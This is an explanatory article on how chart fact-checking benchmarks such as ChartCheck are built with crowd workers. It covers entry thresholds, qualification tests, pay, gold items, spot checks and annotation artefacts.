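# Crowdsourcing claims for a chart fact-checking benchmark: worker qualification, gold items and annotation artefacts

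## The task and the stages of building a dataset for it

Chart fact-checking is the task of deciding whether a chart supports or refutes a written claim. It is part of automated fact-checking, in which researchers build models that compare claims with evidence. Until recently, that evidence was mostly text or tables. Charts are an obvious addition because people use them to persuade. Campaigners in the Brexit referendum circulated them, and during the pandemic opponents of COVID-19 measures drew their own from public data. To measure how well a model handles the task, researchers need a benchmark, a fixed collection of charts and claims with a known answer for each pair. Paid workers recruited online usually write the claims and decide the answers, and many of the problems a benchmark can have arise at this stage.

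### One chart, two claims

*ChartCheck* (Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) introduces its benchmark with a pie chart of electricity production in Romania by energy source. The caption credits 2010 data from ANRE, the Romanian energy regulator. Two claims go with the chart. The chart supports the first, "Hydro is the primary source of energy for electricity production in Romania," because hydro has the largest share, at 36%. It refutes the second, that half of the country's electricity in 2010 came from gas, because gas has only 10%.

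To check the gas claim, a reader finds the gas slice, reads its value and sees that it is not fifty percent. To check the hydro claim, they read the hydro slice and compare it with all the others. The caption is part of the evidence because it gives the year mentioned in the gas claim. A full ChartCheck entry has five parts: the claim, the chart image, its caption, the label, and a sentence or two explaining the label (for the gas claim, that gas supplied ten percent).

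Akhtar, Cocarascu and Simperl (2023), in *Reading and Reasoning over Chart Images for Evidence-based Automated Fact-Checking*, chose the labels "supports" and "refutes" rather than "true" and "false" because they describe only how a claim relates to the evidence supplied with it. *ChartCheck* (Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the benchmark paper, also explicitly takes no position on whether any of the claims holds in the real world.

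The Romanian example shows how much this matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its own statistics, and in the IAEA's *Romania tables* coal, lignite and peat together produced 20,742 gigawatt-hours in 2010, against 20,243 for hydro. That is 34.0% of the total against 33.2%. By those figures the hydro claim is wrong, if only just. The claim also names no year, and by 2020 hydro leads comfortably in the same table, with 15,701 gigawatt-hours to coal's 9,482. Anyone who wanted to mark the claim "true" or "false" would have to pick a year and then decide whose statistics to believe. To mark it "supported by this chart", they only need to read the chart. (The gas claim fails on either source. The agency's figures put gas at about 12%.)

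The drawback is that a model which knows the agency's figures, and so answers "refutes" to the hydro claim, gets the item wrong. The benchmark therefore cannot reward a model for noticing that a chart is mistaken. In practice, some claims also require outside knowledge. The ChartCheck instructions told workers to avoid other sources and their own knowledge, but when Akhtar and colleagues sorted 230 test claims by the kind of reasoning each needed, "world knowledge & commonsense" was one of the nine kinds they found.

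Because ChartCheck has only two labels, the chart must also be able to settle every claim. "Hydro's share in Romania is growing" could not be used with this chart, because a pie chart for one year neither supports nor refutes it. *ClimateViz* (Su, Si and colleagues), a later benchmark of climate charts, pairs 49,862 claims with 2,896 charts and adds a third label, "not enough information", for such cases. The ChartCheck paper suggests a third label as future work.

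### Why workers write the claims to order

Collecting existing claims would be cheaper than crowdsourcing new ones. This could conceivably work for supported claims, since people who publish a chart tend to write sentences that agree with it. Refuted claims are harder to find. A usable one has to be about the particular chart, definite enough to check, and contradicted by what the chart shows, and few people print a sentence like that beside their own chart.

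Misinformation fills the gap less well than one might expect. Akhtar and colleagues cite Lisnic and colleagues, who analysed Twitter posts and found that people who mislead with charts mostly do it through bad arguments about them, such as cherry-picked time frames, arbitrary thresholds and causal errors. One post used a chart to argue that deaths in Sweden had not risen during the pandemic, although the data for 2020 were incomplete. The chart does not refute this claim, and an annotator judging strictly from the image would probably label it supported, because the fault lies in what the chart leaves out. Claims gathered from social media would therefore include many cases that a support/refute label handles badly.

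So researchers ask people to write the claims, and they usually find enough people through a crowdsourcing platform, a website where anyone with many small jobs can pay strangers to do them. The ChartCheck team used Amazon Mechanical Turk between December 2022 and May 2023. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* describe it as a marketplace for virtual tasks that need human intelligence. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform for years, explains that employers, called "requesters", post work for approved workers to complete, including surveys, content moderation and AI training data. The platform once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Dataset builders can therefore reach many workers, but they never meet them.

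Researchers repeating ChartCheck's procedure will now need a platform other than Mechanical Turk. Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would close the service permanently on 30 September, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

### ChartFC: old claims, new charts

ChartFC, an earlier benchmark by three of ChartCheck's authors, was designed to avoid the expense of writing claims by reusing those from TabFact, a 2020 dataset in which Mechanical Turk workers wrote statements about Wikipedia tables. TabFact has 117,784 labelled claims and about 16,000 tables. If a program can turn the relevant part of a table into a chart, the existing claim and label can be used for that chart.

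Akhtar and colleagues built their dataset in three steps. First, a program matched the words of each claim to the column headers and cells of its table. If a word matched several columns, the program chose the one with the smallest edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. Second, the program cut each table down to the columns mentioned in the claim, keeping only cases with at most two such columns and at most twenty rows. Third, the researchers used standard Python plotting libraries to draw each remaining table as a bar chart, varying the orientation of the bars, their colour (green, blue or pink) and the background. This produced 15,886 pairs of claims and charts, with 8,829 claims supported and 7,057 refuted.

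In a manual check for damage from the conversion, 92 of 100 random entries had claims that could be verified against the chart. Six had lost a column that the claim depended on, and two had carried over a wrong label from TabFact. An 8% error rate is tolerable for a dataset that required no new writing, though a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate.

The charts are the larger weakness. One of them plots athletes against their rank, with Usain Bolt at 1 and Andy Stanfield at 2. It reproduces two table columns, but a person would hardly draw it. Every chart is a bar chart. The claims are about tables, so their writers had no reason to mention a colour, a slope or the position of a line. ChartFC defends the automatic method for the control it gives over the difficulty of the task, but also outlines an alternative, which is to select real charts, have people with some skill at reading charts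 write claims that each chart supports or refutes, and then have the claims checked. ChartCheck more or less follows that procedure.

### ChartCheck's stages

The charts come from Wikimedia Commons, the media repository behind Wikipedia, where volunteers upload images for free reuse. Akhtar and colleagues pulled images from the categories for horizontal and vertical bar charts, line charts, English pie charts and scatter plots, then used a language detector to keep those with an English description, which left 2,498 charts. People made these charts for their own purposes, with legends in odd places, 3D pies and sometimes several plots in one image, but the charts don't come with their underlying data tables.

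In the filtering stage, three workers looked at each chart image and flagged it if it was not in English, unreadable, or not understandable, for instance because the legend was missing. Majority voting removed about a third of the collection, leaving 1,684 charts.

A different group of workers then wrote the claims. For each chart, a worker wrote one claim that the chart and caption supported and one that they refuted, and explained both. Workers completed and submitted the charts in bundles of seven, called tasksets, although the instruction screen reproduced in the published paper gives the number as five. Automatic checks removed claims that were too short, too vague or merely negated, and the researchers read a sample by hand before paying. The finished dataset has about six claims per chart, three of each kind, which implies that about three workers wrote claims for a typical chart.

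Another group then checked the claims and explanations, again with three workers on each. They saw each claim with its intended label and rewrote the claim if it did not match. They could also fix incomplete or wrong explanations. In both this stage and the filtering stage, the authors mixed in items with known answers to catch careless workers.

The last stage covered only the test data. Postgraduate computer science students went through all 1,920 test claims, fixing typing errors, wrong labels and explanations that did not fit. They also rewrote "simple" claims, those needing only one type of reasoning, to make them harder. It makes sense to take the most care over the claims that decide a model's score. However, the test claims now differ from the other 8,560 because their labels have had an extra check and students, rather than crowd workers, wrote some of their wording.

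Akhtar and colleagues divide the result as follows.

| Set | Charts | Claims | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,532 | 7,607 | 3,871 | 3,736 |
| Validation | 672 | 953 | 494 | 459 |
| Test set t1 | 669 | 939 | 487 | 452 |
| Test set t2 | 151 | 981 | 503 | 478 |
| Total | 1,683 | 10,480 | 5,355 | 5,125 |

The two labels are nearly balanced, with 51.1% of all claims supported, so a model would score barely above chance by always giving the more common answer.

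In the chart column, the same chart can count towards several sets. Only t2 consists of charts that occur nowhere else. The training and t2 charts add up to the full total of 1,683, so every t1 chart must also be a training chart. The claims in t1 are new to a model fine-tuned on ChartCheck, but it has already seen each chart with other claims and their answers. In principle, t2 is therefore the better test of whether a model can read an unfamiliar chart.

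The published scores on t1 and t2 differ only slightly. The best fine-tuned system, which translated each chart into a table and then classified the claim, scored 75.0% on t1 and 72.5% on t2. OpenAI's GPT-4V, prompted without any ChartCheck examples, scored 73.8% and 72.0%, while people scored 95.7%. GPT-4V dropped by nearly as much as the fine-tuned system despite having no ChartCheck training, so t2 may be a little harder, and there is little evidence that the fine-tuned system benefited from having seen the t1 charts.

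The text of both versions of the paper gives 9,300 collected claims and explanations, but the table of the finished dataset totals 10,480. The stages after writing, as described, correct claims and do not add any, so the extra 1,180 have no stated origin; perhaps 9,300 is an earlier count that nobody updated. The table's total is safer to use, since its rows add up. The table also has 230 more supported claims than refuted ones. If every worker wrote one claim of each kind, some claims must later have changed label or been dropped, but the paper does not record how many or at which stage.

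If some labels in a benchmark built this way are wrong, a model can lose marks for reading the chart correctly. Even if every label is right, the wording of the claims can give the labels away, so that a model can score well without the chart.

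## Choosing and qualifying the workers

For ChartCheck, Akhtar and colleagues admitted workers from English-speaking countries who had at least 1,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk and an approval rate of at least 95%. These workers then had to pass a chart-literacy test. The instructions included worked examples with the researchers' labels and the reasons for them. Different people wrote and verified the claims. The researchers set the pay above the minimum wage, based on the time workers had spent on pilot tasks.

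TabFact, the table dataset that supplied ChartFC's claims, had a lower entry threshold. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) recruited workers from five English-speaking countries who had more than 500 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Most of their quality control came after the writing. They read one statement from each submission before accepting it, and in a final round other workers still rejected roughly 18% of the supported statements and 27% of the refuted ones, which gives some idea of how much bad work gets past an entry threshold.

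### Entry thresholds

When a requester rejects a task, the worker loses the pay and their approval rate falls. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) calls this rate a de facto reputation score. It covers every kind of task, so a worker with a thousand approved receipt transcriptions looks the same as one with a thousand approved graph labels. A 95% floor is also fairly loose. A worker with 1,000 approved tasks can have 52 rejections and still qualify, whereas a 99% floor would allow ten.

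Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, tested how well these thresholds predict good work. The study recruited about fifteen workers for each combination of three approval-rate bands (97–98%, 98–99% and 99–100%) and five experience bands. One task was to mark every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document, and the other was to rate the sentiment of ten short texts. Kummerfeld scored the answers against labels in existing datasets. On the first task, fewer than a quarter of the workers with approval rates below 99% reached a score of 80. In a follow-up with workers above 99% who had at least 1,000 approved tasks, 60 out of 92 did. The low-approval groups also did worse on the sentiment task, though many more workers did well on it.

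By this evidence, ChartCheck's 95% floor was too low to help much, since it admitted workers from both of the bands that performed badly and others from below the range Kummerfeld tested. The groups were small, though, and neither task involved charts or writing. *Crowd Guilds* (2016) found no significant correlation between Mechanical Turk's reputation signals and workers' measured accuracy. Both results could be true if these signals distinguish between workers only near the very top of the scale.

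Requirements for workers' past approval rates vary widely. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) collects recommendations that run from 90% approval with 100 tasks to 99% with about 2,500. *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (2024) reports requiring 99% and 10,000 tasks, while *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), on a dataset about how long events last, reports just 95%. The higher floors mostly exclude newcomers. A worker with 100 submissions falls below 99% at the second rejection, while one with 10,000 can have a hundred rejections and still meet the floor. A 99% floor therefore selects partly for people who have been on the platform a long time, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be better at reading charts.

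### Tests of reading

A qualification test measures a worker's ability to do the job more directly than an approval rate does. The most detailed evidence comes from *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), which tested Mechanical Turk workers for the job of judging summaries of articles. All 200 applicants already had approval rates of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. They learned six yes/no criteria, such as whether everything in the summary also appears in the article, and then applied all six to three summaries. The test included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick certain answers, which 62 people failed to follow. Of the rest, eight matched the researchers' ratings throughout and eighteen made a single mistake.

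Those 26 went on to an endurance task of ten longer assignments, about an hour's work, and twelve finished it. Zhang and colleagues then asked those twelve to do a new task, comparing summaries with a reference text. Eight completed it within a week, and their agreement score was 0.534, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.080 for 276 workers who had met only the entry thresholds. The difference comes from the test and the endurance task together, so the study can't show how much the test achieved alone.

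Agreement among the selected workers doesn't show that they were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 correlated with the experts' at 0.83 on the same sample, so the experts' ratings were at least predictable. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their procedure finds people who agree with one another and that correctness needs a separate check. Correctness is easier to check for charts than for summaries, because a claim such as "gas supplied 10%" has a right answer that a test can score workers against.

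Several later projects use a qualification test that resembles the real task. For the study of fact-checking explanations, applicants looked for errors in two explanations, and the researchers kept only the four people whose markings closely matched their own. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) describes an English test that mirrors the actual fact-verification task, and also requires an approval rate of at least 90% and 500 accepted tasks. If the test is good, there is less reason to be strict about the approval rate. The test items can come from a pilot. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four questions on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly, so a wrong answer is unlikely to be a difference of opinion, but such items also tend to be easy.

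Akhtar and colleagues mention ChartCheck's literacy test in one sentence of their recruitment appendix, without giving its questions or pass mark. Papers in the field often leave out details of annotators' qualifications. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers reported how they recruited annotators. They reported whether annotators were trained for only 18.7% of tasks, and how well annotators knew the language for 24.0%.

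### A test of writing

A typical chart-literacy test shows a chart and asks a question with four possible answers, such as which slice is largest or what value a bar has. This suits workers who filter charts or verify claims, but it is not enough for workers who write claims, because a person can get every question right and still be unable to write a false claim that sounds plausible and needs the chart to refute it.

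In *SemEval-2021 Task 9*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of claims about tables in scientific articles. They first had the open crowd on Appen, a crowdsourcing platform, write the claims, but found them "very poor" and hard to check automatically. They then gave the writing to Appen's hourly staff, who could ask questions and get feedback. They still used the open crowd to verify claims, at three cents each.

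A writing test for a chart benchmark could show applicants a bar chart of yearly visitors to a museum, with 80,000 in 2019, 30,000 in 2020, 45,000 in 2021 and 70,000 in 2022. Applicants would write one supported and one refuted claim, each using at least two bars, and explain each in a sentence. A good answer would pair the supported claim "Visitor numbers more than doubled between 2020 and 2022" with the refuted claim "By 2022 the museum had won back all the visitors it lost in 2020". "The museum had no visitors in 2020" should fail as a refuted claim because hardly anyone would believe it, even without the chart. "Visitor numbers did not rise after 2020" should also fail because it is only a true sentence with "not" added.

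Two people mark each applicant's answers. The first sees the claims without the chart and strikes out any that look false at a glance. The second sees the chart and the claims, but not the intended labels, and decides whether the chart supports or refutes each claim. The second marker then checks that the explanation cites the right bars. A claim earns a point if the first marker keeps it, the second marker's verdict matches the intended label, and the explanation is correct. With three charts and two claims for each, an applicant might need five points out of six.

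This is only a design, and a pilot would have to show that people who pass the test go on to write better claims. Marking also takes researchers' time. At five minutes per applicant, 200 applicants would take about 17 hours. If applicants took a multiple-choice test first and 13% passed, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, 26 writing tests would remain, which would take a little over two hours to mark.

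### Training and separate groups

Worked examples with reasons, like ChartCheck's, take little effort to provide and probably help. Zhang and colleagues also made applicants summarise the instructions in their own words before the test. It is hard to tell how much such training contributes, because these projects introduced it together with their other quality measures. Examples can also limit the variety of claims workers write. If every sample refuted claim swaps one number for another, many workers will probably do the same, so the examples should show several kinds of error.

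The main reason to separate writers from verifiers is that writers know what they meant. Someone who wrote "output fell sharply" while looking at one line will read it the same way when checking it, and miss that the chart has two lines. Separate groups can also take different qualification tests. Judging by their account, Akhtar and colleagues gave every worker the same literacy test. Adding a writing test would have cost more, but only the writers, one of the three groups, would have needed it.

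A strict screen can leave too few workers. If the twelve who passed Zhang and colleagues' procedure had written all of ChartCheck's 10,480 claims, they would have averaged more than 870 each, and their habits of phrasing would appear throughout the dataset. A model could learn those habits instead of reading charts. This risk is a reason to pass a few dozen competent writers rather than the best ten, and to cap how many claims each may write. It matters less for verifiers, who mostly judge sentences that other people wrote.

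### Pay, unpaid tests and rejections

TabFact's workers earned $0.45 for five simple statements, which took 4.2 minutes on average, and $0.75 for five complex ones, which took 6.8 minutes. That works out at about $6.43 and $6.62 an hour, both below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Recent projects tend to pay more. The 2025 study with the four test questions paid $12 an hour on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and the 2024 study of explanations aimed for $15 to $20.

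Paying workers more is fair, but it doesn't seem to replace screening. In Kummerfeld's sentiment task, three workers who posted reviews reported earning between $22 and $51 an hour, yet workers with lower approval rates still did poorly.

To meet these thresholds, new workers have to do what Kummerfeld calls qualification labour, building up a record, mostly on badly paid tasks, before the better requesters will let them in. From workers' posts on Reddit, Kummerfeld estimated that reaching 5,000 approved tasks takes about 2.25 months, or nearly 200 hours at 20 hours a week. At the same pace, ChartCheck's 1,000 tasks would take about 39 hours and TabFact's 500 about 19. These are rough figures, since people who post their progress may not be typical. Meeting a threshold doesn't guarantee a decent wage either. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) gives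 a median of $2.63 an hour for tasks with any qualification requirement and $2.45 for tasks without one. Tasks that required a certain approval rate paid a median of only $2.30.

Qualification tests can add more unpaid or underpaid work. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for a test that took about half an hour, by their own hourly figure of $2. The 174 people who failed got nothing more. The whole search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the twelve workers it found. Paying all 200 applicants the federal minimum for that half hour would have added roughly $525 before platform fees, doubling the cost of the search, but that is still small for a project that buys thousands of claims.

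Kummerfeld prefers to set a low threshold or none, pay a broad group for a short first task, and invite back the people who did it well. For a chart benchmark, the first task could be the literacy test, followed by a paid writing test for those who pass. This costs the researchers some money, but weak applicants are paid for their time. It also suits newer workers and depends much less on which work other requesters accepted.

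Rejections deserve the same care. A writer's taskset in ChartCheck held fourteen claims and fourteen explanations, or about 500 words at the dataset's average lengths. The researchers read one claim and its explanation before accepting the work. If they reject a taskset over that one pair, the worker loses the pay for all of it and gets a rejection on their record, which can disqualify them from other jobs. Zhang and colleagues rejected none of the workers who failed their test. A reasonable rule is to pay for honest attempts, stop inviting people whose work is poor, and reject only work done in bad faith. A clear example of bad faith is submitting the same sentence as both the supported and the refuted claim, for which Akhtar and colleagues banned workers.

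Automatic checks raise a smaller version of the problem. If the ChartCheck interface blocked workers from submitting, for instance because they had failed the gold items, they kept their approval rate but presumably were not paid for their time.

### Crowd, volunteers, students or experts

The choice of platform may matter as much as the thresholds. In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) asked workers on Prolific to judge political statements that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had already rated. The averaged judgments of ten workers matched the experts' true-or-false verdict 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% and 58.0% in two earlier studies on Mechanical Turk. But La Barbera and colleagues had also shortened the task, split the screen into steps, rewritten the instructions, used newer statements and raised the pay to about $10.80 an hour.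 They did not try to separate these effects. A ChartCheck-style project can expect reasonable work on Prolific, but the platform may not explain all of the gain.

For ClimateViz, the benchmark of climate charts, Su and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers on Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help with research projects. Six people worked on each chart, with a field guide, sample answers to practise on and a live discussion board for difficult cases. They described the chart and wrote at least one true claim that needed statistical reasoning. Two domain experts then kept or discarded each claim. The final dataset has 15,100 supported claims, or about five per chart. A language model wrote the false claims, so ClimateViz doesn't show that volunteers can write them, which is the harder half of ChartCheck's job.

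Volunteers work without wages, and people who spend an evening annotating sea-level charts are likely to care about them. It is less clear that they would annotate a mixed collection from Wikimedia Commons. Someone also has to check their work, and in ClimateViz the experts reviewed the claims of all three kinds.

Graduate students can read charts, follow long instructions and be asked to redo work. The 2025 study with the task-like English test paid three postgraduates $30 an hour. If a student needs three minutes per claim, checking ChartCheck's 1,920 test claims at that rate would cost about $2,900, and checking all 10,480 would cost about $15,700. The cost helps explain why ChartCheck's postgraduates saw only the test set. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the crowd's work on their development and test sets was not good enough, so three of them corrected the statements themselves.

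| Who does the work | Cost | Scale | Skill | Range of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd | About $6.50 an hour in TabFact, $12 or more in recent projects | Over 100,000 statements in TabFact | Depends heavily on the screen | Wide, unless a few people do most of the writing |
| Hourly staff | A rate the platform sets | 10,000 statements for Wang and colleagues | Can ask questions and take feedback; in that project, often weak English | Medium |
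| Volunteers | No wages, but costly checking | Six people on each of 2,896 charts for Su and colleagues | Motivated by the subject; untested on false claims | Wide |
| Graduate students | About $30 an hour | A few thousand claims | Good at reading and correcting | Narrow |
| Domain experts | Probably the highest | Best kept for checking | Best where the charts share one field | Narrowest |

The hourly staff's English was a problem. They wrote 10,000 statements, to which some sentences from the articles were added, but only 4,506 of the combined set passed verification, and most of those removed had grammatical errors. For a general chart benchmark, an arrangement close to ChartCheck's makes sense, with a well-screened crowd for most of the writing and students for the test set. Domain experts would add little, because the charts cover subjects as unrelated as Romanian electricity and Mexican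 elections.

### Workers' own opinions

Screening workers for skill doesn't remove their views. *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the two Mechanical Turk studies that La Barbera and colleagues later improved on. The researchers found possible biases in an existing dataset, then registered their hypotheses and collected new judgments from about 300 workers. The workers generally rated statements as truer than the experts did. The more they liked the speaker, the more they overrated the statement, and the most confident workers were the least accurate. Workers with a stronger belief in science made larger errors, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The study found no clear sign that workers favoured statements from their own party.

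La Barbera and colleagues found that Democrats and independents were about 76% accurate and Republicans 65%, while the whole crowd reached 81.7%. They take this as a case for a mixed crowd, but part of the gap may arise because a smaller group supplies fewer judgments per statement, which makes its average noisier.

These were political statements, which workers could research online. ChartCheck's claims have no speaker to like or dislike, and workers can check them against the chart, so the effects should be weaker, though they may not disappear. A worker who writes a false claim about vaccination rates may choose the kind of falsehood they associate with the other side, and one who verifies it may look less carefully if it fits what they believe. Workers' tendency to rate statements as truer than they are could also lead them to miss some refuted claims mislabelled as "supported".

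Screening people by opinion would be intrusive, and these results give little basis for choosing whom to exclude. General reasoning tests don't look promising either. Draws and colleagues gave their workers a cognitive reflection test, a few puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and the scores did not predict accuracy. The questionnaires also put people off. Of the 2,742 people who started the task, 75% gave up, nearly all of them by the time they reached the first statement. La Barbera and colleagues dropped the puzzles in their redesign, and 73% of their workers finished.

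## Checking workers with gold items and spot checks

A qualification test shows that a worker could read a chart when they took it, but not whether they are still looking at the charts by their fortieth taskset, when clicking through quickly earns more per hour. Akhtar and colleagues therefore kept checking workers during the job. They used gold items for filtering charts and verifying claims, which have definite answers, and read samples of the writing by hand.

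### Gold items in ChartCheck

Akhtar and colleagues labelled 50 charts themselves for the filtering job and 40 items for the verification job. Each seven-item taskset contained two of these gold items and five new ones, and workers could submit it only if they labelled the gold items correctly.

A worker guessing between two labels gets both gold items right 25% of the time, so the check blocks three out of four guessed tasksets. (One sentence in the paper's appendix could mean that the check blocked only workers who missed both items, in which case a guesser gets through 75% of the time.) An honest worker who is right 90% of the time gets both items right 81% of the time, so the check also blocks nearly one in five of their tasksets.

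A worker whose submission is blocked also learns that something was wrong. If they can change their answers and resubmit, a guesser can work through the four possible combinations of answers to the two gold items. Even without knowing which two of the seven items are gold, a worker who guesses all seven afresh each time passes on the fourth attempt on average, and six well-chosen sets of answers guarantee a pass. An honest worker has to reconsider all seven answers to find one mistake, and may change a correct answer to a new item to a wrong one along the way.

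The gold items also take up 29% of the judgments but produce no new data. Three workers checked each of the 10,480 claims, which makes 31,440 useful judgments. At five per taskset, these fill about 6,300 tasksets. Two gold items in each makes about 12,600 gold answers, so workers would have seen each of the 40 gold items more than 300 times on average.

With a pool that small, regular workers soon recognise the gold items. If the interface draws two of the 40 at random each time, a worker who has done 20 tasksets has seen about 64% of the pool (1 − 0.95²⁰). Workers never see the same new claim twice, so any claim they recognise must be gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann et al., 2021) lists this among the known problems of small pools. *SemStyle* (2018), an image-captioning project, never showed a worker the same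 gold item twice. Under that rule, a pool of 40 lasts each worker 20 tasksets, and ChartCheck would have needed at least 315 verifiers or a bigger pool.

### Choosing the items

A gold item must have only one defensible answer. "Gas supplied 10% of Romania's electricity in 2010" would work for the pie chart of Romanian electricity, but "Gas plays a minor role" would not, because a careful worker could hesitate over it. One wrong label in a pool of 40 gold items would appear in one taskset in twenty, or about 310 times over the whole verification job, and would block the workers who had read the chart correctly.

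SemStyle revised or removed a few gold questions that workers kept missing, then enlarged the pool with questions on which all three annotators had agreed. Google's patent *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a similar routine that retires old items and drops ones that are too subjective. Unanimous items tend to be easy, so a pool made only of them tests whether workers are looking at the charts but would rarely catch someone who always misreads a chart with two axes. The pool should also include some harder items that still have a clear answer, such as a claim that requires adding up two slices.

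The labels also need to be balanced. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a worker who sorted websites and marked nearly all of them G, getting 99.9% of the G sites right and 99.2% of the X sites wrong. If 90% of the sites were G, the worker's overall accuracy would be 90%, so a plain error rate isn't enough to expose this kind of spammer.

Workers in ChartCheck's filtering job could also do well by always giving the most common answer. About two thirds of the charts were usable, so a worker who never flags anything is right about two thirds of the time. If the two gold items in each taskset had the same mix, that worker would pass both about 45% of the time. If each taskset instead had one usable and one unusable gold chart, the worker would never pass both. In the verification job, each claim arrives with its intended label, so the easiest strategy is to accept everything. Half of the gold items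 in that job should therefore carry a deliberately wrong label, even though wrong labels are much rarer among the real claims.

Finally, gold items have to look like the other items. Researchers who write their own will probably produce tidier sentences than the crowd, and regular workers may notice. It is safer to take real claims from an early batch, label them carefully and leave the typing errors in.

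### Scoring instead of blocking

The two gold items in a single taskset give very little evidence about a worker, so researchers can accept every taskset, keep a running score for each worker, and decide later whose work to keep. After 20 tasksets, a worker has answered 40 gold items. The table compares blocking with a rule that drops anyone who got fewer than 34 of the 40 right.

| Worker's true accuracy | Blocked at a given taskset | Dropped after 20 tasksets |
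|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 75% | Practically always |
| 75% | 44% | 90% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.3% |

Blocking stops the mediocre worker a little over twice as often as the good one, while the score drops the mediocre worker nine times as often. The score still misjudges about one in ten workers of each kind, so 40 answers is a modest number for telling workers who are right 75% of the time from those who are right 90%. Guessers are much easier to spot. After five tasksets, requiring at least eight right answers out of ten catches about 95% of them. Each guesser will have given 25 useless judgments by then, which the researchers can discard and pay to replace. The same minimum would also catch about 7% of the workers who are right 90% of the time, so at that stage a low score is better treated as a reason to look more closely at the worker.

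Scoring is also fairer to workers. Kummerfeld points out that workers who fail screening questions partway through a task have already done unpaid work, and mentions a project that instead removed its weakest quarter of workers after collection. With that approach the researchers pay for bad work, which is another reason to put the gold items early.

In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied how many gold items a long-serving worker needs on tasks with numerical answers, such as estimating prices. Their rule of thumb, as Hettiachchi and colleagues report it, is the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For the 140 labels in 20 tasksets, that would be 12 gold items rather than 40. The rule may not carry over well to two-way labels. If workers had to get at least nine of 12 gold items right, about 7% of guessers would still pass, and telling good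 workers from mediocre ones would be harder than screening out guessers.

Gold items can also be used to train workers. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around every face in a photograph and tried five ways of improving the boxes, including bonuses, pay by the number of faces and smaller tasks. Only "visible gold", where workers get feedback on their accuracy as they go, helped. Testing both at the start and at regular intervals worked better than either alone. The best version also adjusted the testing during the job and added warnings and bonuses. It raised the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% compared with no visible gold. In a chart task, the interface could show a worker who accepted the gas claim that the gas slice is only 10%. That worker can't be tested on the same item again, so the pool of gold items has to be larger.

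### Spot checks and time limits for writers

Gold items don't work for writing tasks because there is no answer key. *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012) calls such tasks open questions, since nobody can list the acceptable answers in advance. A worker could write any number of true or false sentences about a pie chart. A researcher can prepare a model answer but can't mark other people's answers against it.

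Akhtar and colleagues therefore checked workers by reading one randomly chosen claim and its explanation from each submitted taskset. They banned workers who gave the same sentence for both labels. This is easy to judge without the chart, because one of the two labels must be wrong.

If two of the 14 claims in a taskset are bad, reading one at random finds a bad claim 14% of the time. Over ten submissions with two bad claims each, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 79%. So the check is good at finding persistently careless workers but poor at keeping out individual bad claims. After ten submissions the worker has probably been caught, but the collection contains 20 bad claims that someone has to go back and find. Reading two claims per submission would raise the chance to 27% for one taskset and 96% for ten.

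ChartCheck's 10,480 claims amount to about 750 tasksets, so checking one claim per taskset means reading about 750 claims. With 50 writers, researchers could instead read every claim in each writer's first taskset, about 700 in total. This would expose a bad writer before they wrote hundreds more claims, but it would miss someone who starts well and gets careless later. Reading many claims at first and fewer later covers both cases, and it gives the researchers feedback to send to the writer.

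*VQA Therapy* (2023), which built a dataset about differing answers to questions on images, repeatedly checked ten random submissions from each of 20 workers during the first three days and explained what was wrong. At the first inspection 12 workers passed without any issues, at the second 18, and at the third all 20. After that, the team reread the work of anyone who chose certain unusual answers more than 1.25 times as often as the average worker. A chart project could similarly reread the work of the writers whose claims verifiers correct most often.

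Akhtar and colleagues also set minimum times, which for writers was five seconds per chart. Two claims and two explanations of average length total about 72 words, which take nearly two minutes to type at 40 words a minute, so the limit can stop only scripts and very fast pasting. A higher limit would not necessarily help. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, the time workers spent correlated at 0.227 with the share of correct labels they found, and at only 0.036 with the share of their labels that were correct.

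### Workers who hand the job to a language model

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just before Akhtar and colleagues began collecting their data. ChatGPT could not yet take images, so a worker who wanted its help would have had to type in the caption or the numbers. Some may have done so, and one random spot check per taskset would probably not have caught them, because a chatbot's claims are usually fluent and to the point.

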